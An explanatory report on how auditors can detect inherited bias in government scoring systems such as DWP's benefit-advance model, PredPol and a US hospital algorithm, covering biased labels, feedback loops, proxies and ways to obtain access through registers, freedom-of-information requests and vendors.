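# Auditing government algorithms for inherited bias

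## What these systems are and why they are hard to see into

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person, or gives officials a score, flag or ranking to help them decide. Governments use them to choose which benefit claims to check, which defendants to treat as high risk and which job seekers to help first. Many of these systems contain a model, which is a formula that a computer has worked out from past cases. If officials treated a group unfairly in those cases, the formula can repeat the unfairness. Inherited bias is the disadvantage this causes the group, and an audit for inherited bias is an organised attempt to find out whether it has happened, to whom and how badly.

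Much government software contains no learned model. A speaker at a hearing of the French Assemblée nationale pointed out that the state has calculated benefits and taxes by computer for sixty years, and distinguished those systems from ones that predict a situation from past cases. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) distinguishes the two kinds by how their rules are made. People write the rules of a traditional algorithm, and auditors can usually read them, whereas a learned model gets its rules from data, and nobody can be certain beforehand what they will be.

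The best-documented current example is in benefit fraud. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for advances, which are early payments to people who cannot wait for their first Universal Credit money. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, according to the official record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Judges in parts of the United States receive scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that Angwin, Larson and colleagues examined in *Machine Bias* (2016). In 2017 the Dutch police began to roll out a nationwide system that scores places rather than people, marking the squares of the map where burglaries are most likely. The US Internal Revenue Service ranks tax returns by how much an audit would probably change them. In 2018 the Flemish employment service, VDAB, introduced a model that estimates each job seeker's chance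 of finding work within six months.

### One claim, from past cases to caseworker

Ruth, an invented claimant, has just left a violent husband, moved to another town and opened her own bank account. She claims a benefit and asks for the largest advance she can get.

The agency (also invented) has a file of 50,000 earlier requests that its staff reviewed. These are the training data, the past cases from which a model learns patterns. Each case has a label, the recorded outcome that the model is meant to predict. Here the label is "fraud" or "no fraud", and staff entered "fraud" 4,000 times. That suggests that the base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, is 8 percent.

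It only suggests it, for two reasons. A label is somebody's decision. In the real British system the training target comes from the outcomes of past advance requests, and the department's fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when an official refused the payment. No court has found anything. The other reason is that the agency has labels only for requests that somebody chose to review. What happened in the rest, nobody knows. This problem has the name selective labels, and it will not go away in later sections. (DWP softens it by mixing a random control group into the requests that staff review. On its figures the model finds fraud risk about three times as effectively as random selection does.)

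The file also holds features, single items of information about each person. During training, a program adjusts the weight on each feature until the scores fit the labels as closely as it can manage. Suppose that it ends with these weights:

| Feature | Weight | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Bank account less than a month old | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Moved house in the past three months | +0.8 | +0.8 |
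| Asks for the largest possible advance | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Earlier claim that ended without trouble | −0.7 | 0 |
| Total | | −0.5 |

A standard formula turns the total $z$ into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. For Ruth that gives 0.38. The agency flags anyone who scores above a threshold, which it has set at 0.30, so the system flags her. If she had stayed at her old address, her total would have been −1.3 and her score 0.21, and the money would have gone out without a review. Managers choose the threshold, which is not learned in training, and they base it largely on how many reviews staff can handle. If they had set it at 0.40, the system would not have flagged Ruth.

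Ruth's request now goes to a caseworker. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes the same arrangement at DWP, where staff review the claims that score above a threshold. DWP does not tell the employee the risk rating or that the model flagged the case. This is a sensible way to keep the flag from influencing the employee's judgment, but it also means that the caseworker could not tell Ruth why she came up for review even if she asked.

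DWP stresses that a human always makes the decision, but the model still determines who faces extra scrutiny. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, argued that many discrimination risks are similar whether the computer decides alone or an official decides with its help. The harm from a mistaken flag can be small, though. DWP reports a median delay of one day for requests that the British model flags and staff then approve.

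### Direct and indirect discrimination

Ruth's sex appears nowhere in the table. She may still have a complaint, because the law forbids more than open unequal treatment.

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex, race or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. The British Equality Act lists nine of them. A model that added 0.5 for being a woman would discriminate directly. Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. American law calls the direct kind disparate treatment and the indirect kind disparate impact. As Zuiderveen Borgesius explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020), indirect discrimination under the European Convention on Human Rights depends on a practice's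 effect and requires no intent.

Suppose that most people who move house in a hurry and open a new account are women. The recent move is then a proxy, a feature so closely tied to a protected characteristic that it can stand in for it. Deleting "sex" from the file would not prevent the system from treating women differently, because it could still use the recent move.

An agency can still defend such a feature. The European Court of Human Rights accepts an unequal effect if the practice has a legitimate aim and its burden is reasonably proportionate to that aim. Preventing fraud is plainly a legitimate aim, so the argument in Ruth's case would depend on how much fraud the house-move feature helps to catch and how many honest women it sends to review, both of which an audit can measure. The test sets no fixed cut-off, so it is hard to say in advance how large a gap is unlawful.

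Computer scientists use the American terms with slightly different meanings. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses disparate impact for unequal outcomes and disparate treatment for an unequal process. It classes reliance on proxies as disparate treatment, where a European lawyer would usually speak of indirect discrimination. Examining the process is useful in practice because a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another so that the effects cancel, and the group's overall rate of flags then looks ordinary.

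Ruth cannot detect any of this. To bring a claim of indirect discrimination, she would have to show a disproportionate effect on women, but she knows only about her own case.

### Where the opacity comes from

People call a system a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of this opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, a lack of technical knowledge among the people looking, and the complexity of machine-learning models at the scale that makes them useful. Burrell separated them because they call for different remedies. For example, a freedom-of-information request can overcome secrecy, but it doesn't make a complex model easier to understand.

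Secrecy is the easiest to illustrate. In its public record of the advances model, DWP withheld seventeen entries under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, the exemption for law enforcement. They included the model's architecture, the description of its training data and its name. The usual argument is that fraudsters who knew the features would adjust their claims to avoid detection. Even a watchdog with access to a model may be unable to disclose what it learns. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, visited DWP and saw classified information about the model. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA said it was assured that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor and that the safeguards work, but it could publish no detail, so outsiders have to take that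 on trust. Even if nationality is not a risk factor, that mainly answers the question about direct discrimination.

Official answers can be accurate but uninformative. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department uses no such model "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It contained no referral figures. The denial is consistent with the public record, since the advances model sends requests to an employee for review before payment, but someone who read only the reply would be unlikely to guess that the model exists.

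Secrecy often has commercial reasons as well. The public body that uses a system is the deployer, and the company that supplies it is the vendor. A vendor may refuse to reveal its method by claiming that it is a trade secret. The maker of COMPAS did so, according to *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* (2026). DWP's model involves no outside company, so the only obstacle there is the state's own secrecy.

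Insiders can lack knowledge too. The NAO warned that public bodies often lack the skill to build models and may take one from a supplier without understanding how to maintain it or keep it lawful. It added that its auditors need to understand common programming languages and how developers build models.

Complexity is a different kind of obstacle, because an expert with the complete code can calculate any one person's score and still be unable to state in general what the model does. Ruth's table has five lines, but a model built from gradient-boosted trees, a common modern type, may consist of hundreds of small decision trees, each applying a few yes-or-no tests and adding a little to the score. A recent house move might raise the score for a young applicant with a new account and lower it for an older applicant without one, so a house move has no single weight to look up.

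A simple scorecard like Ruth's therefore has only the first two sources of opacity. Anyone with the table could check her score with a calculator, but the agency may keep the table secret, and a claimant or a judge may not know how to read it. In France, secrecy alone has made a risk score hard to check. The national family-benefits agency, CNAF, uses the score to pick some of its checks (CNAF, 2026), and the new version it presented to its ethics committee has just 17 variables (CNAF, 2025). The campaign group La Quadrature du Net had earlier published the code of an older version, with its variables and weights, in *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*. In January 2026 CNAF put the source code of its current model online for the first time. Five days later, according to a court filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026), the agency was still defending the secrecy of the version in dispute.

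Published weights aren't enough to check a system for bias either. An auditor can see from them that a house move lowers a person's score by 0.8, but needs records of people to find out how many women have moved house.

### What an audit is and how much the auditor may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. In audits for inherited bias, the central requirement is that the system should not put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. How much an auditor can establish depends on their access to the system, which the paper sorts into levels.

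With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs, runs them through the system and studies the outputs. This allows a paired test, in which the auditor runs the same case twice with one trait changed, such as Ruth with her move and then without it. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal information. White-box access opens the model itself, which for a fraud score means the weights or the trees. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" for access to the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own tests. It can also include help from the developer's staff. An auditor would need this last kind of access to discover that the training data recorded a case as fraud when a caseworker said no.

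The paper argues that auditors need more than a system's outputs, because their choice of inputs skews the results, a model can pass a simple statistical test and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs to pass it. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, flatly disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024). Her audits use all the available historical data, so they show how the system treated actual people. They are meant to establish whether something is going wrong, leaving whoever repairs the system to find the cause.

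Casper and colleagues disagree with O'Neil less than it seems. They count data and deployment details as outside-the-box access, so historical records of real cases give an auditor more than what they call black-box access. O'Neil is right that such records can reveal a harm without anyone inspecting the model's internals. But an agency needs to know the cause of the harm to decide whether to drop a feature, retrain the model or stop using it, and the outputs often won't reveal that cause. Much of Casper and colleagues' paper also concerns attacks on large language models, which matter little for a benefit score with a few dozen features.

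*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because an AI system is easy to query repeatedly. That is true of a public chatbot, but nobody outside DWP can run repeated test claims through the advances model. In government, even this lowest level of access usually requires the deployer's consent or a legal power. The labels for access also vary between authors. This paper classes source code as white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as outside-the-box, so an audit report should list exactly what the auditor received.

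The work then runs roughly in this order:

1. Work out how past discrimination could have entered the labels, the features and the selection of cases.
2. Find out which system is in use and obtain access to it.
3. Establish which group each person belongs to.
4. Choose a measure of unfairness, preferably before seeing any results.
5. Check the system's flags against what really happened.
6. Test the model with altered cases and, where access allows, read it.
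7. Examine what staff do with the flags.
8. Repair and re-test the system, or withdraw it.

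## How a model inherits discrimination from past records

An audit starts with the past cases, because the auditor needs to know how discrimination got into those cases to decide which records to ask for. Staff may have decided unfairly, looked harder at some people than at others, or recorded something slightly different from what the agency cares about. The model may also use a protected characteristic directly or infer it from other features. A system can have several of these faults.

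### Labels that are human decisions

If a model's training labels record whether recruiters invited each applicant to interview, the model learns to predict the recruiters' decisions, including any prejudice in them. A high score means that the recruiters would probably have invited that person. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that selected applicants in the 1980s with a program based on its earlier admission files. The staff who made those earlier decisions had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program discriminated against the same groups.

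The better-known case comes from a private company, Amazon, which set up a team in 2014 to build software that would give job applicants between one and five stars. According to the Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from CVs that the company had received over ten years. Most of the CVs came from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the models did not treat men and women alike for technical jobs. They marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

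The report relies on five anonymous sources who knew the project. It gives no scores or error rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. Amazon declined to discuss the technology's problems. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they looked at its recommendations. It isn't certain that biased decisions caused the problem. Dastin does not say what label the models learned from, and models trained on CVs mostly from men might favour men's vocabulary even if the recruiters had been fair. The same sources said the tool also recommended unqualified people and gave results that looked almost random, so bias was not its only fault. The medical school is a clearer example because the label there was the staff's own choices.

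Measuring a model's accuracy against past decisions won't expose this kind of bias, because a model that copies the staff's prejudice perfectly gets a perfect score. An auditor needs new decisions on the old cases. One way to get them is to take a sample of files, remove whatever reveals the person's group, and ask new reviewers to decide them again. If the original staff often refused women whom the new reviewers would accept, but seldom refused such men, the labels are biased. A quicker check is to look for heavily weighted features that reveal a person's group but nothing about their fitness for the job, as the word "women's" did.

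### Records of enforcement

Labels can be accurate in every case and still mislead, because an agency records errors only in the claims it investigates. Suppose two groups of 10,000 benefit claimants each include 1,000 people with an error in their claim. The agency investigates 20 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B, perhaps because its staff are more suspicious of A. It picks people at random within each group, and its investigators find every error in the claims they open. They record 200 cases in A and 100 in B.

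What a model learns from this depends on how the agency treats the 17,000 people it did not investigate. If it counts them as honest, the model learns an error rate of 2 percent for A and 1 percent for B, and it rates A as twice as risky although the two groups are the same. If the agency then divides its next 3,000 investigations in proportion to those rates, it investigates 2,000 people in A and 1,000 in B and again finds 200 and 100 cases, so the new data seem to confirm the old. If it instead investigated 3,000 people in A and nobody in B because A looked riskier, it would find 300 cases in A and none in B.

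Training only on investigated cases removes the gap between the groups if the agency picked people at random within each group and checked them all equally well. The training data then contain 200 errors in 2,000 claims from A and 100 errors in 1,000 claims from B, so the model learns a rate of 10 percent for both. Real investigators may do neither. If they investigate people in A on a hunch but people in B only after a strong tip-off, 300 of the 1,000 claims they open in B might contain an error. The model will then rate B as three times as risky as A, which penalises the group that the agency used to investigate less. If they instead pick at random but check A's papers thoroughly and miss half of the errors in B, the model will again rate A as twice as risky as B.

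| Cases in the training data | Learned rate, group A | Learned rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with uninvestigated people counted as honest | 200 / 10,000 = 2% | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Investigated only, picked at random | 200 / 2,000 = 10% | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Investigated only, B picked on strong tip-offs | 200 / 2,000 = 10% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Investigated only, half of B's errors missed | 200 / 2,000 = 10% | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |

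Training on investigated cases removes the effect of how many people staff chose from each group, but not the effect of how they chose them or how hard they looked. This is a practical concern for a model like Rotterdam's, which was trained on welfare recipients the city had already investigated. Only a random sample, checked with equal care, would show the true rates for each group.

Police records have the same weakness. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) measured it by comparing police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that did not rely on police data. They chose drug crime because a national health survey asks people about drug use, and they applied the survey's results to a simulated population with the same make-up as the city's. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two clusters of neighbourhoods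 with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then gave these records to the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm predicts the crime rate in area $r$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_i \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

where $\mu_r$ is the area's usual rate and every past incident in the area, at time $t_i$, adds a bump that fades. The number $\theta$ sets how much one incident adds in total, and $\omega$ sets how fast the effect fades. Nothing in the formula refers to race, but the only incidents it contains are recorded ones. In Oakland it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same. Lum and Isaac also tried assuming that officers would find 20 percent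 more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. They added those extra crimes to the data each day, and the forecasts for the targeted areas pulled further and further away from the rest.

This was a simulation. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigated PredPol, noted that it used none of the predictions that police departments had actually received. Critics also objected that the study used arrests while PredPol uses crime reports, and that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum answered them in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The study's data were in fact crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest, and the article had simplified the wording. Lum chose drugs because a survey existed to compare the records with. That is a good reason, but it leaves open how skewed the records are for burglary, where the victim usually has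 a motive to call the police.

The loop does not depend on dishonest or careless officers. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved this with a model of one officer and two areas. An urn holds $n_A$ balls for area A and $n_B$ for area B, in line with past records. Each morning somebody draws a ball, sends the officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, which happens with probability $\lambda_A$ in one area and $\lambda_B$ in the other, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is therefore

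$$\frac{\lambda_A n_A}{\lambda_A n_A + \lambda_B n_B}$$

when it ought to be $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$. The record multiplies crime by attention, exactly as in the benefit example. If both areas have the same crime rate, the division of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck, and the system never learns that the areas are equal. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, the share of patrols that goes to the second area tends towards 100 percent.

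Crime reports from residents weaken the loop, because they also come from places where no officer went. Ensign and colleagues modeled two areas of Oakland, where the area with more crime should get 56.7 percent of the patrols. When the urn model included only crimes that officers discovered, that area got all the patrols. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, their formula puts the area's share at about 60 percent, which is slightly too high. They could remove the remaining error by discarding more of the discoveries from heavily patrolled areas, a form of reweighting. But in their runs of PredPol's own algorithm, the forecasts remained prone to the loop even with many reported crimes. The formula also assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues,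 2026) describes earlier work on Bogotá, in which a simulation predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom go to the police.

The main counterevidence comes from a field trial in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers in three police divisions received a map with twenty small boxes in which to target burglary, car theft and theft from cars. A random draw decided whether an algorithm or a human analyst chose that day's boxes. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the racial make-up of people arrested. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but more crime occurred there, and arrests per crime were the same or lower.

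Two of the authors, Brantingham and Mohler, helped develop the method, but random assignment provides strong evidence whoever runs the trial. The result is narrow because it compares the algorithm with analysts, whose maps may have been just as skewed, and because a trial that switches between the two from day to day can't reveal a feedback loop that builds up over years. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or on offences that officers have discretion to pursue.

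The feedback loop does not always affect the group one would expect. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing using Baltimore's crime records, and compared PredPol's algorithm with simply sending officers to recent hotspots. Both methods produced a feedback loop. PredPol's forecasts were more accurate and, on average, more even between Black and white neighbourhoods, but their bias grew faster. In some runs, the surplus of police went to white neighbourhoods. Because a loop magnifies whatever imbalance it starts with, an auditor should test for bias in both directions.

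An auditor can look for a group whose share of recorded cases simply follows its share of checks. In the benefit example, A has twice as many cases as B but also twice as many investigations, and investigations find errors at the same rate in both. The auditor can also separate cases that officials discovered from those that other people reported, and see whether the same areas or groups stand out in both. If several versions of the model exist, the auditor can compare them. If attention to one group rises with every retraining while a survey or other outside source stays flat, the cause is probably a feedback loop. The auditor should also ask the developers how they handled people who were never checked.

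### Predicting the wrong thing

In American hospitals, commercial programs select patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to one of these programs. They could see its inputs, scores and label, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The program did not use race. Its label was how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

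The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An audit that only compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, which was the top 3 percent of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. This gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They got less care, for reasons that probably include poverty, transport and distrust of doctors, so an accurate forecast of their costs understated their needs.

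In the study's best-known result, Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the cut-off, and the share would have been 46.5 percent without the bias. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents this as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the 46.5 percent came from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They tested the effect of changing the target separately, by training new models. The top group was 14.1 percent Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7 percent Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the target therefore nearly doubled the share but left it well below 46.5 percent.

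The change reduced accuracy only a little. The patients whom the second model ranked highest accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs and 14.8 percent of active chronic conditions. For the cost model, the figures were 16.5 percent and 10.5 percent. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed its results. When the researchers and the company tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess of illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84 percent. Doctors, who made the final decision on most enrolments, had done little to correct the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected from random enrolment within each band of scores.

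A public agency can make the same mistake, because it also tends to predict whatever its database contains. Even if every label is correct, an agency that wants to catch deliberate fraud but trains its model on all overpayments will probably send investigators to people whose earnings change from week to week, since they have more chances to make honest errors.

To detect this, an auditor needs data from outside the training set. The auditor takes people with the same score and compares the groups on the outcome the agency cares about, measured from another source, as the researchers did with diagnoses and blood tests. The agency's paperwork can also help. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to establish who chose the objective, which alternatives those people considered, and why the measure represents the underlying goal. If nobody at the agency can name an alternative, the agency probably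 chose a target that was readily available.

### Using the characteristic openly

Developers sometimes give a model a person's sex or nationality directly, so it doesn't have to infer them. The Austrian employment service, AMS, planned to use age, gender, education and other features to sort job seekers by their chance of finding work, with an employee confirming or correcting each result. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) reports that AMS would give regular support to people with medium chances, give less to people with high chances because they would soon find work anyway, and refer people with low chances to another facility.

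In a version of the formula that the developers published in 2018, being a woman lowered the score by 0.14, on the same scale as in Ruth's table. This lowers an estimate of 50 percent to about 47 percent. The model derived the number, which no programmer chose, from records in which women found work less often than men with otherwise similar features, perhaps partly because employers discriminate. Even if the model describes the labour market correctly, as a defender could argue, the service would still be treating two people differently because one of them is a woman.

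The deduction can help or harm her. If it moves her from the high group to the medium one, she gets more support, and *On the Impact of Explanations* notes that in theory the model's biases would direct help to disadvantaged people. If it moves her from medium to low, she loses the regular programme. The first empirical evaluation, *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025), found that, contrary to what the formula would suggest, the model wrongly put women in the high group, so the service would have given them low priority for support. The model also misclassified more than 30 percent of job seekers overall, which Achterhold and colleagues judged too many for practical use.

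An auditor can't tell from the sign of a coefficient which group a model's mistakes hurt. A model can deduct points from women and still rate them too highly, possibly because the coefficient compares a woman with a man who is the same in every other respect, while the errors depend on the whole score. A young woman with good qualifications may score high even after the deduction, and if the model underestimates the obstacles she then meets, she misses out on help. The sample may matter too, since the evaluation used data on young job seekers in Vienna, and older women elsewhere could fare differently.

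In the more straightforward case of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority gave applications a risk score based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was discriminatory. By then officials had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that many could not afford. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The score was only part of the cause, because the tax authority also pursued groups of parents on little evidence and reclaimed whole years of benefit over small mistakes. These practices made a high score far more dangerous than a mistaken flag at DWP, which typically causes a one-day delay.

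Open use of a protected characteristic is the easiest fault to find if the auditor can get the list of features. The characteristic may be listed under another name, such as country of birth or type of residence permit. If the agency keeps the list secret, the auditor can run a paired test, changing only the characteristic to see whether the score changes.

### Deleting the characteristic

Ferrara calls it naive to respond to this problem by deleting the offending feature, because the proxies remain. Agencies that learn of the problem will usually want to delete it. PredPol presented the absence of race data as a guarantee, saying that it "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found in other systems. The hospital program also left out race, but that did not help the patients it underrated.

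Even after an agency deletes group membership from its file, a proxy such as district can still lead it to investigate one group more than another. Suppose that 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B in the earlier example live in the north of a city, and the rest live in the south. The agency keeps the district in the file and still counts uninvestigated people as honest. In the north, the 8,000 people from A account for 160 recorded cases and the 2,000 from B for 20, a combined rate of 1.8 percent. In the south, 40 cases from A and 80 from B give a rate of 1.2 percent. The gap in the scores is smaller than before, but if the agency spends its 3,000 investigations on the district with the higher score and picks people there at random, it will investigate about 2,400 people from A and 600 from B.

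Before the deletion, a person in A was twice as likely as a person in B to face an investigation. Now that person is four times as likely. Deleting a characteristic can increase a disparity because a threshold can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in treatment.

A proxy can be a combination of many features rather than a single conspicuous one like a district. Amazon edited its models to be neutral to the terms it had caught, but Dastin's informants said the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. A verb like "executed" reveals very little about an applicant's sex, but a model with 50,000 terms can combine many such small hints.

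Auditors can search for proxies by training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the features. If it predicts well, the features contain that information, but the system may not use it. Ferrara's thesis describes a more direct test. It calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's score (in Ruth's case, +1.2 for the new bank account and +0.8 for the move) and uses the second model to predict the characteristic from those contributions alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the system is treating the groups differently.

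A difference in contributions does not prove unlawful discrimination. The contributions will also differ if one group opens more new accounts, and the agency may be able to justify using that feature. Both tests also require the auditor to know the characteristic for at least some of the people in the file, and the agency may have deleted it in an effort to be fair.

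## Finding the system and getting access to it

Nearly every check described so far needs information the agency holds, such as the meaning of the label, the list of features or the records of people nobody investigated. An auditor can't ask for this information without knowing that the system exists, and agencies don't always make that easy to find out.

### Public registers

A register is a public list in which government bodies describe the algorithmic systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one. The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022, which was voluntary at first, and Britain has required central government departments to publish transparency records since 2024. DWP's record, with its many withheld entries, is typical of what an auditor can expect. An auditor can learn from it that a model exists and roughly what it is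 for, but not enough to check the model.

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. The register lists systems from only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. The others may use no AI or may not have reported it, and a reader can't tell which. Of the listed systems, 21.4 percent use personal information, and the entries for another 24.4 percent don't specify the data. An auditor looking for systems that score people would therefore start with roughly 90 entries and have to ask about another 100.

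About 86 percent of the systems are for the government's own staff. Many of these only find or summarise documents, but a risk score that only an officer sees can still affect the person it describes. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry gives almost no information about what officers do with the flags. Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments, although Canadian rules require agencies to complete and publish them for automated decision systems. They cite an earlier count in which only 4 percent of 303 government tools had a public assessment.

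The immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to process visa and permit applications, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues could not find it in the register and do not know whether the department left it out or described it in other words. An auditor should therefore search by department and task as well as by name, and compare the register with contracts, staff manuals and answers to parliament.

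Das and colleagues studied the register's entries, not the systems, so officers may have training and human review that an entry does not mention. A register is a good source of leads, but an auditor has to check its contents and omissions against other sources.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Most democracies let anyone request government documents, and much of what the public knows about fraud scores comes from journalists' requests. Feathers's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* describes the most successful attempt. Reporters at Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, asked governments across Europe for the documentation, evaluations, code and training data of models that predict welfare fraud. It took them nearly two years to get what they needed to test one model.

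That model came from Rotterdam, the only city to release its model file, which turns a person's features into a score. It did so after a year of negotiation. The city released the training data by accident, when officials sent the reporters some charts without realising that the charts' source code contained the data. Auditors cannot plan around such a mistake, and it also disclosed records about welfare recipients without anyone's approval.

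Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, two years before the reporters published their results. A retired model is probably easier to release, since nobody can cheat a system that no longer runs. An auditor who receives a model should ask when it was in use, because results from an old version may not hold for its replacement.

American requesters have generally received less. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked public agencies about Fraudcaster, a commercial product for detecting benefit fraud. According to Feathers, many agencies never replied, which is illegal. Others sent their contracts, which required the vendor to deliver validation tests. When EPIC asked for the results, agencies stalled or called them confidential. In Michigan, lawyers for people whom an unemployment system had wrongly accused of fraud learned most of what they know about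 the system through lawsuits. Ten years after its launch, one of the lawyers was still unsure whether they had seen the actual algorithm.

EPIC's experience suggests asking for the contract first, because it names other documents that must exist. A request for "the validation report due under clause 7" is harder to dismiss than a request for "information about bias". Requesters can also ask for a list of everything withheld, with the legal exemption for each item, so that they can challenge each exemption on appeal. But these laws usually cover only existing documents. If an agency has never calculated how often it wrongly flags women, it can truthfully reply that it has no such figure.

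### What vendors disclose

Sometimes the agency does not have the documents either. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that sent records requests to 42 American agencies. The study found that the agencies consistently lacked basic information about the systems they used, such as the training data and the features, because the vendors had kept it.

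One remedy is to ask vendors to fill in a form. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has one with 23 open questions. Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 completed forms. Sixteen got the top mark for explaining the product's purpose and limits. Twenty-two got the lowest mark on training data, for answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test.

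In interviews, vendors gave understandable reasons for holding back information. They expected competitors to obtain the forms through public-records requests. Many also build their products on another company's model and do not know what data went into it. Some vendors treated their forms as advertisements because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list.

These forms were voluntary, and many described products such as chatbots for residents or software that checks building permits, so they are weak evidence of how much a vendor of fraud scores would reveal under a contract. But they show that an agency shouldn't accept a completed form as proof that anyone has tested the product for bias.

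Vendors who refuse outright usually claim a trade secret. The law protects such secrets so that companies can recover what they spend on inventions before competitors copy them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that this reason often doesn't apply when the public is the customer. If an agency designs its own system, taxpayers have already paid for the invention. If it orders a custom system, the vendor can include development costs in the price. Only a vendor that sells much the same product to many buyers has a serious claim, and even then it can usually disclose its data sources and error rates without helping a competitor much.

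They add that secrecy protects a scoring system for longer than it protects most inventions. A rival can buy a machine and take it apart, but a fraud score's results are spread across thousands of claimants, and often only the agency can see them all.

An agency has the most power over a vendor before signing a contract. It can make the purchase conditional on receiving the model file, a description of the label and training data, and permission for an independent auditor to test the system and publish the results. After the purchase, it may have to pay for each of these or go without.

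### What the courts have decided

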